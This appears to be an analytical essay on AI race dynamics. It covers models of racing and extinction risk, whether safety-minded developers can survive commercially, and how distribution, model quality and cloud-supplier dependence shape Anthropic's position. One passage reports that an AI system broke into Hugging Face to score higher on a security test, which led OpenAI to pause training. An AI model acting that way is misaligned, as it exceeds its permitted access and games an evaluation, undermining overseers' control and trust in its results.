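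The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real danger. In a version that starts from 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. Gan also fixes the share of computing power that each company spends on safety and assumes that extra companies add no danger unless they change the industry's speed. In this model, as in the 2013 one, a company's safety research and lobbying can't help anyone else.

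*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, shows that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off for building AGI. The paper does find that "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. But a public developer wouldn't have to please investors, and many critics think careful private developers fail because they do.

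There is less evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players in the laboratory game described at the start also responded to what their opponents had done and to how the game had begun. This gives some support to the idea that early caution can spread, though early recklessness could spread in the same way.

### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay

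Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and big investors can supply. Their managers would struggle to justify funding a developer that might refuse to sell its model on ethical grounds, when a less scrupulous developer would take the same money. Critics conclude that a company that puts safety ahead of profit will either change or lose its funding. Its researchers and computing power can then go to a competitor, as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff during the 2023 board crisis showed. On this view, every company still at the frontier will act to maximise profit, regardless of its founding commitments.

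This can happen without dishonesty, because staff can sincerely believe that safety research depends on revenue and that revenue depends on the next release. Their advice to governments may shift in the same way. In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, objected that a New York bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor breaches and threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsor replied that it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. A company might raise an objection like Clark's to protect its profits or because it thought the bill was badly drafted.

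Profit can also be a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses build products on an AI company's system and lose money when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for a safer system, which gives the AI company a selfish reason to make one, and competition among the businesses generally strengthens that reason. But customers pay to avoid their own losses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of AI's harms fall on third parties. A bank will pay for a system that doesn't leak its records, but has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

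The strictest form of the critics' claim already looks wrong. Anthropic put off a training run within weeks of its stock market listing. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown days after filing to go public. Critics have long dismissed such warnings as "doom marketing", a way to advertise how powerful the company's products are.

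But the pauses were temporary, and the proposal depended on others agreeing. Investors may tolerate a delay of a few months and still refuse to fund a company that gives up its place at the frontier for years. Amodei concedes much of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Lockwood quotes. He expects the intense race to make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risk that AI systems act against people's wishes. He believes "the only solution is legislation".

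### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Some critics would object even if a careful entrant lowered the risk. They argue that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. In their view, it is similarly wrong to build a machine that could kill everyone, even if others are building one.

They defend this rule partly by its results. People are bad at predicting the consequences of their actions, especially when they stand to gain, so someone who keeps to firm rules will usually do less harm than someone who reconsiders them whenever the stakes are high. A founder whose shares are worth billions, for example, may need such a rule.

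Defenders reply that the comparison with murder fails because refusing to kill Bob normally leaves him alive, while refusing to build AI may leave everyone facing the same danger from a more careless developer. People also accept exceptions to strong moral rules. Most think Allied soldiers were right to kill in the Second World War, and many who hate nuclear weapons don't want their own country to give them up alone. A defender who judges actions by their consequences will think it right to join the race if doing so makes extinction less likely.

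Critics answer that this argument treats the rival's success as inevitable. Governments could ban training runs above a certain size, and then perhaps nobody would build the dangerous system. A developer that assumes a rival will build it anyway, and asks only how to build it first, will not feel responsible for helping to cause the race.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, also challenges the claim that "if we don't build it, then they will", arguing that racing may not be in developers' interest at all. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma too, but because he thinks many developers want to race.

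*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a way to calculate whether racing is worthwhile for two countries. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If racing brings certain victory but also a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth 0, it is worth 0.85. When *W* is 0.1, losing to a careful rival is worth 0.9, so even a selfish country should prefer to lose. When *W* is 0.5, losing is worth 0.5 and racing looks better. The choice therefore depends largely on how bad it would be to come second and whether the winner would be careful.

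Another objection concerns consent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. People who think it is advancing too quickly have not agreed to bear the risk, and a developer's good intentions don't change that. The objection applies equally to Google and Meta, as many of the critics say; they want no company to build such systems.

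### What critics would do instead

Many critics would put the effort into binding rules. In Gan's model, a limit that covers every company removes the reward for speeding up, while voluntary promises do not. The White House accord of September 2026 asks six companies for internal controls and outside audits, but it sets no penalties and leaves them free to choose their speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would still be 54%, partly because the companies would race harder.

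Rules can limit the speed of development indirectly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices, so they would probably have to rely on the developers' own knowledge at first.

The usual reply is that laws come slowly and stop at national borders. In Anthropic's policy proposals, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Developers can also campaign for rules while they build. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing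 AI development. Some critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. That criticism is only partly fair, since a company that stops its own work can't make its rivals stop, and competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law.

Another course is to do safety research without building frontier models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing wastes much of the research it is supposed to support. Much safety research measures how dangerous a model is, and those measurements are of little use to a company that won't stop when they show that the model is dangerous. Racing also leaves less time for AI systems to do safety research before more dangerous ones arrive.

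*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a different kind of system, Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Scientist AI's developers wouldn't need to win the market for AI agents. They would still need a lot of computing power and someone to pay for it, and their success would not stop other companies from selling agents. Researchers who study other companies' models depend on those companies for access and can lose it.

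The most direct alternative is to stop and say why. Critics argue that if Anthropic closed its main business because it feared killing everyone, the news would frighten the public and its competitors' staff far more than another essay could. Anthropic replies that a lone pause would mostly change who is in front, but it doesn't address this effect on opinion. The joint pause it supports would need both the United States and China to take part, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. That condition is hard to meet, so a company can support a joint pause in principle for years without ever having to stop.

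Rivals might be more receptive than Anthropic's reply assumes. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved the safety problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry agreed on safety standards. A competitor's withdrawal could strengthen people like him inside other companies, or it could just give their employers more customers.

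If Anthropic withdrew from the race as a warning, the strength of that warning would depend on how much the company gave up. If Google's models had already overtaken Claude and taken its customers, the withdrawal would look like an ordinary business failure. Critics who want Anthropic to withdraw as a warning therefore have reason to want it to do so while it is still ahead.

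## Whether distribution is beating better models in AI

Whether distribution is beating better models varies by market, and within a market the answer depends a good deal on whose estimates are used. By late 2026 Google had not taken Anthropic's business customers. By one estimate, Google's share of what companies spend on access to AI models had fallen by more than half in a year. But among the general public, Google's Gemini assistant was gaining on ChatGPT, and makers of ordinary business software were selling AI to their existing customers.

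### Access to models for businesses

A company that wants AI in its own products usually pays a developer for access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company's software send requests to the model. Engineers choose the model and can often replace it by changing a few lines of code and rerunning their tests. Default settings have little influence on these buyers, so the best model has a good chance of being chosen.

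Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40% to 55% between 2025 and 2026 and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These figures come from *2026* (2026), a yearly report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for the report in September, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, and Menlo added its own modelling of the market.

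A few very heavy users drive total spending. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) noted that average spending among respondents rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level, while median spending rose to only 2.2 times. Menlo's shares therefore reflect where the biggest AI users spend their money more than what a typical company does.

How the market is defined also affects how strong incumbents look. In its previous edition, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated total spending without counting chips such as Nvidia's, running models on cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's, or AI features inside existing software. Incumbents are strong in the last two, so leaving them out makes incumbents look weaker than they are.

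Google was growing fast even as its share shrank, but its two main rivals grew faster. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold. If spending on model access grew at the same rate, Google's 9% of the new total would be worth about 2.3 times its 21% of the old one (9 ÷ 21 × 5.4). Google's own figures, reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), show that by the third quarter of 2026 its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

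Customers also paid Anthropic far more per token. In July 2026, it received 65.1% of the spending but handled only 30% of the tokens on a Vercel service that lets software developers switch between models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. Its average price per token was therefore about 4.4 times that of the other providers on the service. Customers could have switched to a cheaper model with little effort, but they still spent most of their money on Anthropic's models.

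Their reasons for switching fit this pattern. heise's *Changing of the guard* reported that in a Menlo survey from mid-2025, 61% of respondents gave better performance as a reason to change supplier, 36% gave price, and 22% gave security and compliance. The last figure is slightly encouraging for safety-focused developers, though "security and compliance" mostly concerns a customer's own data and legal duties.

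### What payments and other surveys show

Ramp, a corporate spending firm, has data on card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American organisations. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. SpaceXAI's share had risen 2.2 percentage points in a month, twice as much as Anthropic's.

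Many of these customers use several suppliers. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or about half of the paying businesses, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's customer count does not change when such a business moves work from one developer to the other.

Ramp's headline figures also count a business that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays $2 million. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supplied 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in the data. That is about 700 of the 70,000 businesses sampled, mostly venture-backed technology and finance companies. The median business spent $16.32 per employee per month.

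Technology companies make up a large part of Ramp's sample, which leaves out big corporations that handle their spending through other systems, such as American Express. It also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. A company that gets Gemini as part of its Google office subscription might not appear as an AI customer, so these data are poorly suited to measuring how much bundling has helped Google or Microsoft.

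These figures better show how the two younger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, compete with each other. Anthropic led OpenAI by 41% to 39% in May and by about 44% to 40% in July. Then OpenAI began to grow faster. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that developers liked OpenAI's new products, while the cost and data-storage rules of Anthropic's Fable model put some customers off. In the week of 7 September, spending on OpenAI's models at OpenRouter overtook spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. In October, Ramp's businesses increased their token spending by 2.1% on OpenAI and 0.5% on Anthropic. So far, the rival most able to take Anthropic's business customers has been OpenAI, which also has safety aims in its founding documents.

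The incumbents do much better in a survey by the news site VentureBeat. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) asked companies which platform they mainly use to run AI agents. Such a platform controls which agents run, what each may access and what happens when a step fails, so it is harder to replace than a model. Of the 162 companies that named one in August, 53 named OpenAI's (33%), 39 Google's (24%) and 18 Anthropic's (11%).

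Marshall also found that 17 of the 45 companies using Anthropic's platform (38%) had made it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 using OpenAI's (69%). Relative to its number of current users, Anthropic had more companies considering it for the coming year than any other widely used platform.

The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered. Microsoft led it in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, largely because different people answered each time. But the August respondents came mostly from medium-sized companies outside the technology industry, which are underrepresented in Ramp's data and have little effect on totals weighted by spending. Such companies have fewer engineers to compare models, so it would make sense for them to buy from an existing supplier.

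Among very large companies, OpenAI led instead, with about 56% of spending on AI models, according to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. a16z is a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey ranked one of its own investments first. The surveys also differed in their respondents and questions. The 100 chief information officers in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to have a 53% share in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Neither survey put Google or Microsoft in the lead.

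### Coding tools

Writing software is the largest single use of AI that businesses pay for. Menlo puts spending on coding tools at an annual rate of $34 billion, 7.7 times the level of the year before. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24 billion of this, up from about $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Companies that started out in AI hold 96% of the market, which leaves incumbents about $1.4 billion.

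Newcomers took most of the growth in AI coding tools, even though Microsoft had both wide distribution and an early start. Microsoft owns GitHub, where a large part of the world's programmers store their code, and makes one of the most popular code editors. Its GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on general sale in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared.

Early coding tools finished a line or a function, while the newer agents take on a whole task by writing the code, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. This made the quality of the model easy to see, since an engineer who gives the same bug to two agents may know within an hour which one fixed it. Microsoft also began offering Claude inside GitHub Copilot, so its distribution became another way to reach a competitor's model.

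Rojas attributes the leaders' position to habit. He argues that a team with tests and reviews built around one assistant will not want to change, but he gives no data for this. The two leaders, Claude Code and Codex, grew 24-fold in a year, partly because many teams were willing to adopt a new tool, and the same teams could do so again. Independent products such as Cursor still grew 2.9-fold, to $10.1 billion, over the same period.

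The market may also be less reliable than its growth suggests. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Customer service's share of the total rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service work to favour cheaper and faster models, which would weaken the advantage of having the best model.

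### AI inside existing business software

Incumbents do best where AI works on records they already keep. They hold 91% of spending on AI for IT departments, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, and Menlo found that they had gained share in all three. (An article by the software investor Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), credits the first figure to ServiceNow alone and the last to Workday alone, but Menlo's figures cover incumbents as a group.)

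Suppose an employee is locked out of a laptop. The company's IT software already holds the request, the record of who owns the machine and the permission to reset it. The software's maker can add an AI agent that resolves the whole problem. A newcomer with a more capable agent would first need access to all three and a security review. The records and permissions are complementary assets in Teece's sense, and a better model doesn't replace them.

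However, the markets that incumbents dominate are small. Menlo puts AI spending at $1.6 billion for IT departments and $0.9 billion for human resources, and the coding market is nearly 14 times as big as the two combined. The newcomers Sierra and Decagon lead in customer service, a $2.7 billion market.

Most of the extra money that businesses spent on AI came from outside their software budgets. Of every extra $100, $55 was new money and $22 came from software budgets. Incumbents defended their existing business well, keeping $13 of that $22 by converting their own customers' licences into AI products.

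Developers of frontier models can still earn income when an incumbent maker of personnel software outsells its rivals, because the incumbent usually rents a frontier model, often from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, instead of training its own. It mainly shuts out start-ups that wanted to sell a competing application. But the model developer loses direct contact with the customer, who may never learn which model the software uses.

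### Consumer assistants

ChatGPT is still the most popular assistant. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that it had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, 200 million more than two months earlier. More than 100 million users were paying by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, compared with roughly 59 million personal and business customers in February.

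Companies count their users differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates monthly users for all the main assistants by one method, and InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026) reported those estimates for the end of May.

| Assistant | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 | The company's own count |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.1 billion a month (46.4% of the market) | 1.2 billion a week, November 2026 |
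| Gemini | 662 million (27.7%) | over 1 billion a month, October 2026 |
| Claude | 245 million (10.3%) | — |
| Meta AI | no more than 5% | about 1 billion a month, May 2025 |
| Copilot | — | 150 million a month across Microsoft's Copilot products, October 2025 |

Estimates of Meta AI's audience depend heavily on how users are counted. Sensor Tower's percentages imply a market of about 2.4 billion users, counting people once for each assistant they use, which gives Meta AI fewer than 120 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had claimed a billion a year earlier. Sensor Tower probably misses most use of the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people don't need to open a separate app. But many of Meta's billion users may have done little more than tap a button in a chat window.

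Google gained share in the first half of 2026. According to Comscore, which measures audiences, ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 17% to 30%. The other five rose from 13% to 20% combined, so Gemini gained about two-thirds of what ChatGPT lost. Comscore did not publish its sample size or a margin of error.

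ChatGPT's share fell while its number of users rose, because the market was growing and people were adding other assistants to the one they already used. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, described consumers trying rival products and working them into their routines. Sensor Tower also found people moving more readily between models. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day and starts asking Gemini ten more has halved ChatGPT's share of their questions without asking it any fewer.

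Sensor Tower's analysts attribute Gemini's growth to its place in Google's other products. That placement reached ChatGPT users who already had a reason to look elsewhere. Some had turned against OpenAI after its agreement with the American defence department in February, and by May an average of 17% of ChatGPT's daily users were seeing advertisements.

Claude grew without comparable distribution. Visits to its website rose 540%, and 73.6% of the traffic came directly rather than through search engines or advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). The share of new users who remained after six months rose from 25% to 45%. A developer can evidently reach a couple of hundred million people by reputation, though Gemini had well over twice as many users as Claude.

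Gemini's growth then slowed. Its monthly users rose about 5%, from 950 million in July to just over a billion in October, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 20% in the two months to early November. If these figures are roughly right, Google's gains in the spring did not begin a steady collapse for ChatGPT like Netscape's.

### Copilot, Gemini and Siri

When Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Office, it tested how much distribution helps an AI product. In January 2026, after selling Copilot for more than two years, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats, about 3% of the more than 450 million Office seats that businesses paid for.

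Price explains some of this. Copilot cost large businesses $30 per user per month on top of Office, whereas Teams had come at no extra charge. But employees often preferred another assistant even when their employer had bought Copilot. The drug company Amgen bought Copilot for 20,000 staff in 2024, and Bloomberg reported about a year later that they were using ChatGPT instead. In surveys by the research firm Recon Analytics, the share of American AI subscribers who called Copilot their main assistant fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026.

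For most of its life, Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so people choosing between it and ChatGPT were choosing between products with similar models. Many chose ChatGPT even though Copilot had Microsoft's distribution. Some already used ChatGPT at home and knew how to get good results from it. A pioneer can therefore keep an advantage through users' habits and product design even after an incumbent obtains the same technology.

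Bing gives similar evidence. Microsoft makes it the default search engine in Windows and added an OpenAI model to it in February 2023. *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reported that Bing's American traffic had fallen 50% over the previous year while ChatGPT's had risen 48%.

Google's distribution has done more for Gemini. Google has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones, and in January 2025 it started paying Samsung to install the app on new phones. At first this produced many occasional users. Google's internal figures from March 2025, which came out in court, gave Gemini 35 million daily users and 350 million monthly users, so about a tenth of its monthly users opened it on a given day. Google estimated that ChatGPT had 160 million daily users and 600 million monthly users, a ratio of more than a quarter. By June 2026 Gemini had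 30% of American prompts, a share that is hard to explain by occasional, accidental use. Google's models had also improved a great deal by then, so distribution and quality rose together, as they did at Microsoft in the browser war.

Google's strongest position is in search, where its AI summaries reach people who never chose an AI product. By July 2025, two billion people a month were seeing them. The number of Google searches grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than at any time in five years, and search revenue rose 12%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Many observers had expected chatbots to take searches away from Google, but ChatGPT has become very widely used without yet replacing Google search.

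Apple had excellent distribution but a weak model. From December 2024 its voice assistant, Siri, could pass difficult questions to ChatGPT if the user agreed. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Gemini models. Controlling the iPhone did not give Apple a good assistant, so it needed a supplier, but it was free to choose one. Siri's users still deal with Apple, which can change the model without asking them to do anything. A developer that supplies a company like Apple may therefore earn income without gaining customers of its own.

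### How strong defaults are

The court case over Google's search business contains strong evidence that defaults still matter, despite Copilot's weak results. Judge Mehta found in 2024 that about half of American searches went through browsers and devices covered by Google's default contracts. Google had estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple devices, and more than $28 billion in net revenue, if Apple replaced it as the default. Google pays for that position presumably because it believes users wouldn't simply change the default back.

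*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports a field experiment that changed the conditions under which American desktop users chose a search engine. When Google's users had to choose actively between search engines, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Most people therefore stayed with Google because they thought it was better, not because changing a setting was too much trouble.

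The researchers then paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks. A third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards, because they liked it more than they had expected. For another group, the researchers changed the default to Bing, and many people never changed it back, though they were free to. Allcott and colleagues calculated that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had correct beliefs about quality and such obstacles to switching were removed.

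A default can thus win users because some people don't pay enough attention to switch and others discover that the product is better than they thought. Both effects should help an incumbent's AI assistant once it is about as good as the pioneer's, but they will do little for one that fails at a task the user cares about. But the experiment compared two long-established search engines that do nearly the same job, whereas AI assistants differ more from one another and change every few months.

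Mehta's September 2025 decision on remedies dealt directly with AI. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, but he barred it from signing exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay for placement, as it does with Samsung, as long as phone makers can offer other assistants. The final judgment limits default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government and several states appealed in February, seeking stronger remedies.

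These rules forbid the kind of contract that did Netscape the most damage. A phone maker can now take money from both Google and OpenAI. But the judgment doesn't stop Google from putting Gemini first on its own phones or in its own search results.

### Whether the incumbents have caught up

Distribution mattered most in the browser war once the products were about equal, so it matters whether Google's models are now as good as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The lead changed hands several times in the autumn of 2026.

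Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its Intelligence Index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and at its highest setting it took first place from Google's model, which had led for less than two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second later that month.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a different index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record of 169 until Fable 5.2 scored 174. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of normal progress. Fable held its lead for less than four months before Epoch AI reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

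A model's rank on either index is only a rough guide to what a customer will get. Developers often earn their scores at slow, expensive settings, and two models with the same average can differ widely at a particular job. Still, all three companies are close enough that a new release can change the order. In that sense Google has caught up, but Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta have not. Meta's Llama had only 7% of businesses' spending on open models, while Chinese models had 89%.

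Google does not yet offer its best models to its widest audience. It first offered Carbon only to a selected group of cybersecurity defenders. Since 9 October, users of the free Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could use before, and consumers need a paid plan for the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Frontier models are expensive to run, so even a company with billions of users can't easily give all of them its best model.

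The market figures also predate every Gemini 4 model, since Comscore's series ended in June and Menlo's survey on 26 September. Google's share of business spending fell from 21% to 9% while many buyers thought its rivals had better models for agents and code. That fall is weak evidence of what those buyers will do if Google's model is the best, or equally good and cheaper.

### Where distribution has decided the outcome

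So far, distribution has been decisive in AI for IT and human resources departments, where a product needs records and permissions that an established supplier controls. It has also kept people searching on Google. In both cases, companies added AI to products their customers already used, and the customers didn't have to compare models.

Distribution has influenced the market for consumer assistants but has not decided it. Much of Gemini's growth probably came from Android and Google's other products, but Copilot and Meta AI also had enormous distribution and have gained far less from it. This difference fits the browser case, in which distribution worked only after the incumbent had a product people were content to use. OpenAI now has some distribution of its own. With 1.2 billion weekly users, it can put a new product in front of more people than most incumbents can.

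In coding and in direct access to models, better models have beaten distribution by a wide margin. Most of the money is in these markets, and users can check the results. These markets also provide most of Anthropic's income, so the company is well protected against rivals whose main advantage is an installed base but vulnerable to any rival with a better model. The smaller customers in VentureBeat's survey may be a warning that this protection weakens as AI spreads beyond technology companies.

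No incumbent has yet offered the same customers a clearly leading model, at a competitive price, as the default option. A Google model led one index for less than two weeks, and most of Google's customers couldn't buy it.

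## Whether a developer can stay independent of the firms that supply it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could gain power over Anthropic even if their own models never overtake Claude. All three rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, sell its models to their cloud customers and offer those customers competing models.

Suppose a bakery rents its ovens from a supermarket chain. The chain owns a seventh of the bakery, sells the bakery's bread for a cut of the price, and stocks its own bread on the same shelf. The chain makes money when the bakery does well, but it could also raise the rent, take a bigger cut, or move the bakery's bread to the bottom shelf.

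Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). It added that they might put their own computing needs, or those of rival developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and might learn things about its business that help them compete. Companies list risks in a prospectus whether or not they have occurred, so the warning is not evidence that either has happened.

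### Selling through competitors

Many companies buy Claude through an account they already have with a cloud provider, which collects the money and keeps a fee. Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026 and reported how fast these sales had grown, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary by 龙. The public filing in October gave the same figure for 2025 and added one for the first half of 2026, which the final prospectus in November extended to September.

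| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The yearly revenue figures are from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The draft attributed the sales up to 2025 to Amazon and Google alone, while the 2026 figures include Microsoft, so the share that passes through Amazon and Google has probably fallen.

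The last two rows imply that cloud providers handled about $6.8 billion, or 40%, of the $17.0 billion Anthropic earned between July and September. Anthropic's reliance on them therefore seems to have peaked, at least for now, although the dollar amount they handle is still growing.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for the 2025 sales. That is 16 cents for each dollar sold through them ($351 million ÷ $2.16 billion). The rate may since have risen sharply. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that increase came from the $7.8 billion of cloud sales, the cloud providers were keeping at least 34 cents per dollar. The two figures may cover different payments, and a fee based on profit would rise automatically as Claude became cheaper to run. But a doubling of the rate in one year is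 also what one would expect if the cloud providers were using their position to charge more, and the published figures don't adequately explain it.

Anthropic counts the full value of each cloud sale as revenue and treats the cloud provider's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it sets the prices and provides the service, so accounting rules require it to count the full amount. The choice makes little difference to the measure of dependence. Subtracting the fees from both cloud sales and total revenue lowers the cloud share of 2025 revenue from 47% to about 43%.

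Cloud providers also learn Anthropic's prices and terms, and they hold some of its money for a while. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. A dispute with either could delay payments to Anthropic, even when it has its own contract with the customer.

Anthropic argues that the arrangement is a strength because the cloud providers' sales forces bring it customers on a scale no single company could easily match. Its growth makes that plausible, since a firm with $41 million of revenue in 2023 could hardly have built its own worldwide sales force by 2025.

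### Long promises to suppliers, short ones from customers

Anthropic has to reserve computing power years before it knows how much it will need. Its October prospectus showed at least $475 billion in cloud computing commitments, and up to about $750 billion including chip leases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An amended filing a week later put its total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The payments are spread over roughly two decades.

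These totals combine firm promises with looser ones. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the largest cloud contracts. The Google figure below is the November update.

| Supplier | Promised spending | Period ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $121.3 billion, minimum | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
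| Amazon | $110 billion, minimum | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, minimum | May 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |

SpaceXAI, another competitor, can also cancel on 90 days' notice, which makes its contract with Anthropic the easiest for either side to end.

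Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its cloud suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, or roughly $1 for every $44 of its cloud commitments. It has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years. It has also become less reliant on a few large customers. Two customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, but none exceeded 10% in the 2026 figures reported by McEachran (2026) in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

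A price war would hurt Anthropic, which already had an operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent 58% of its revenue on compute, or about $9.8 billion. Other costs were about $7.7 billion.

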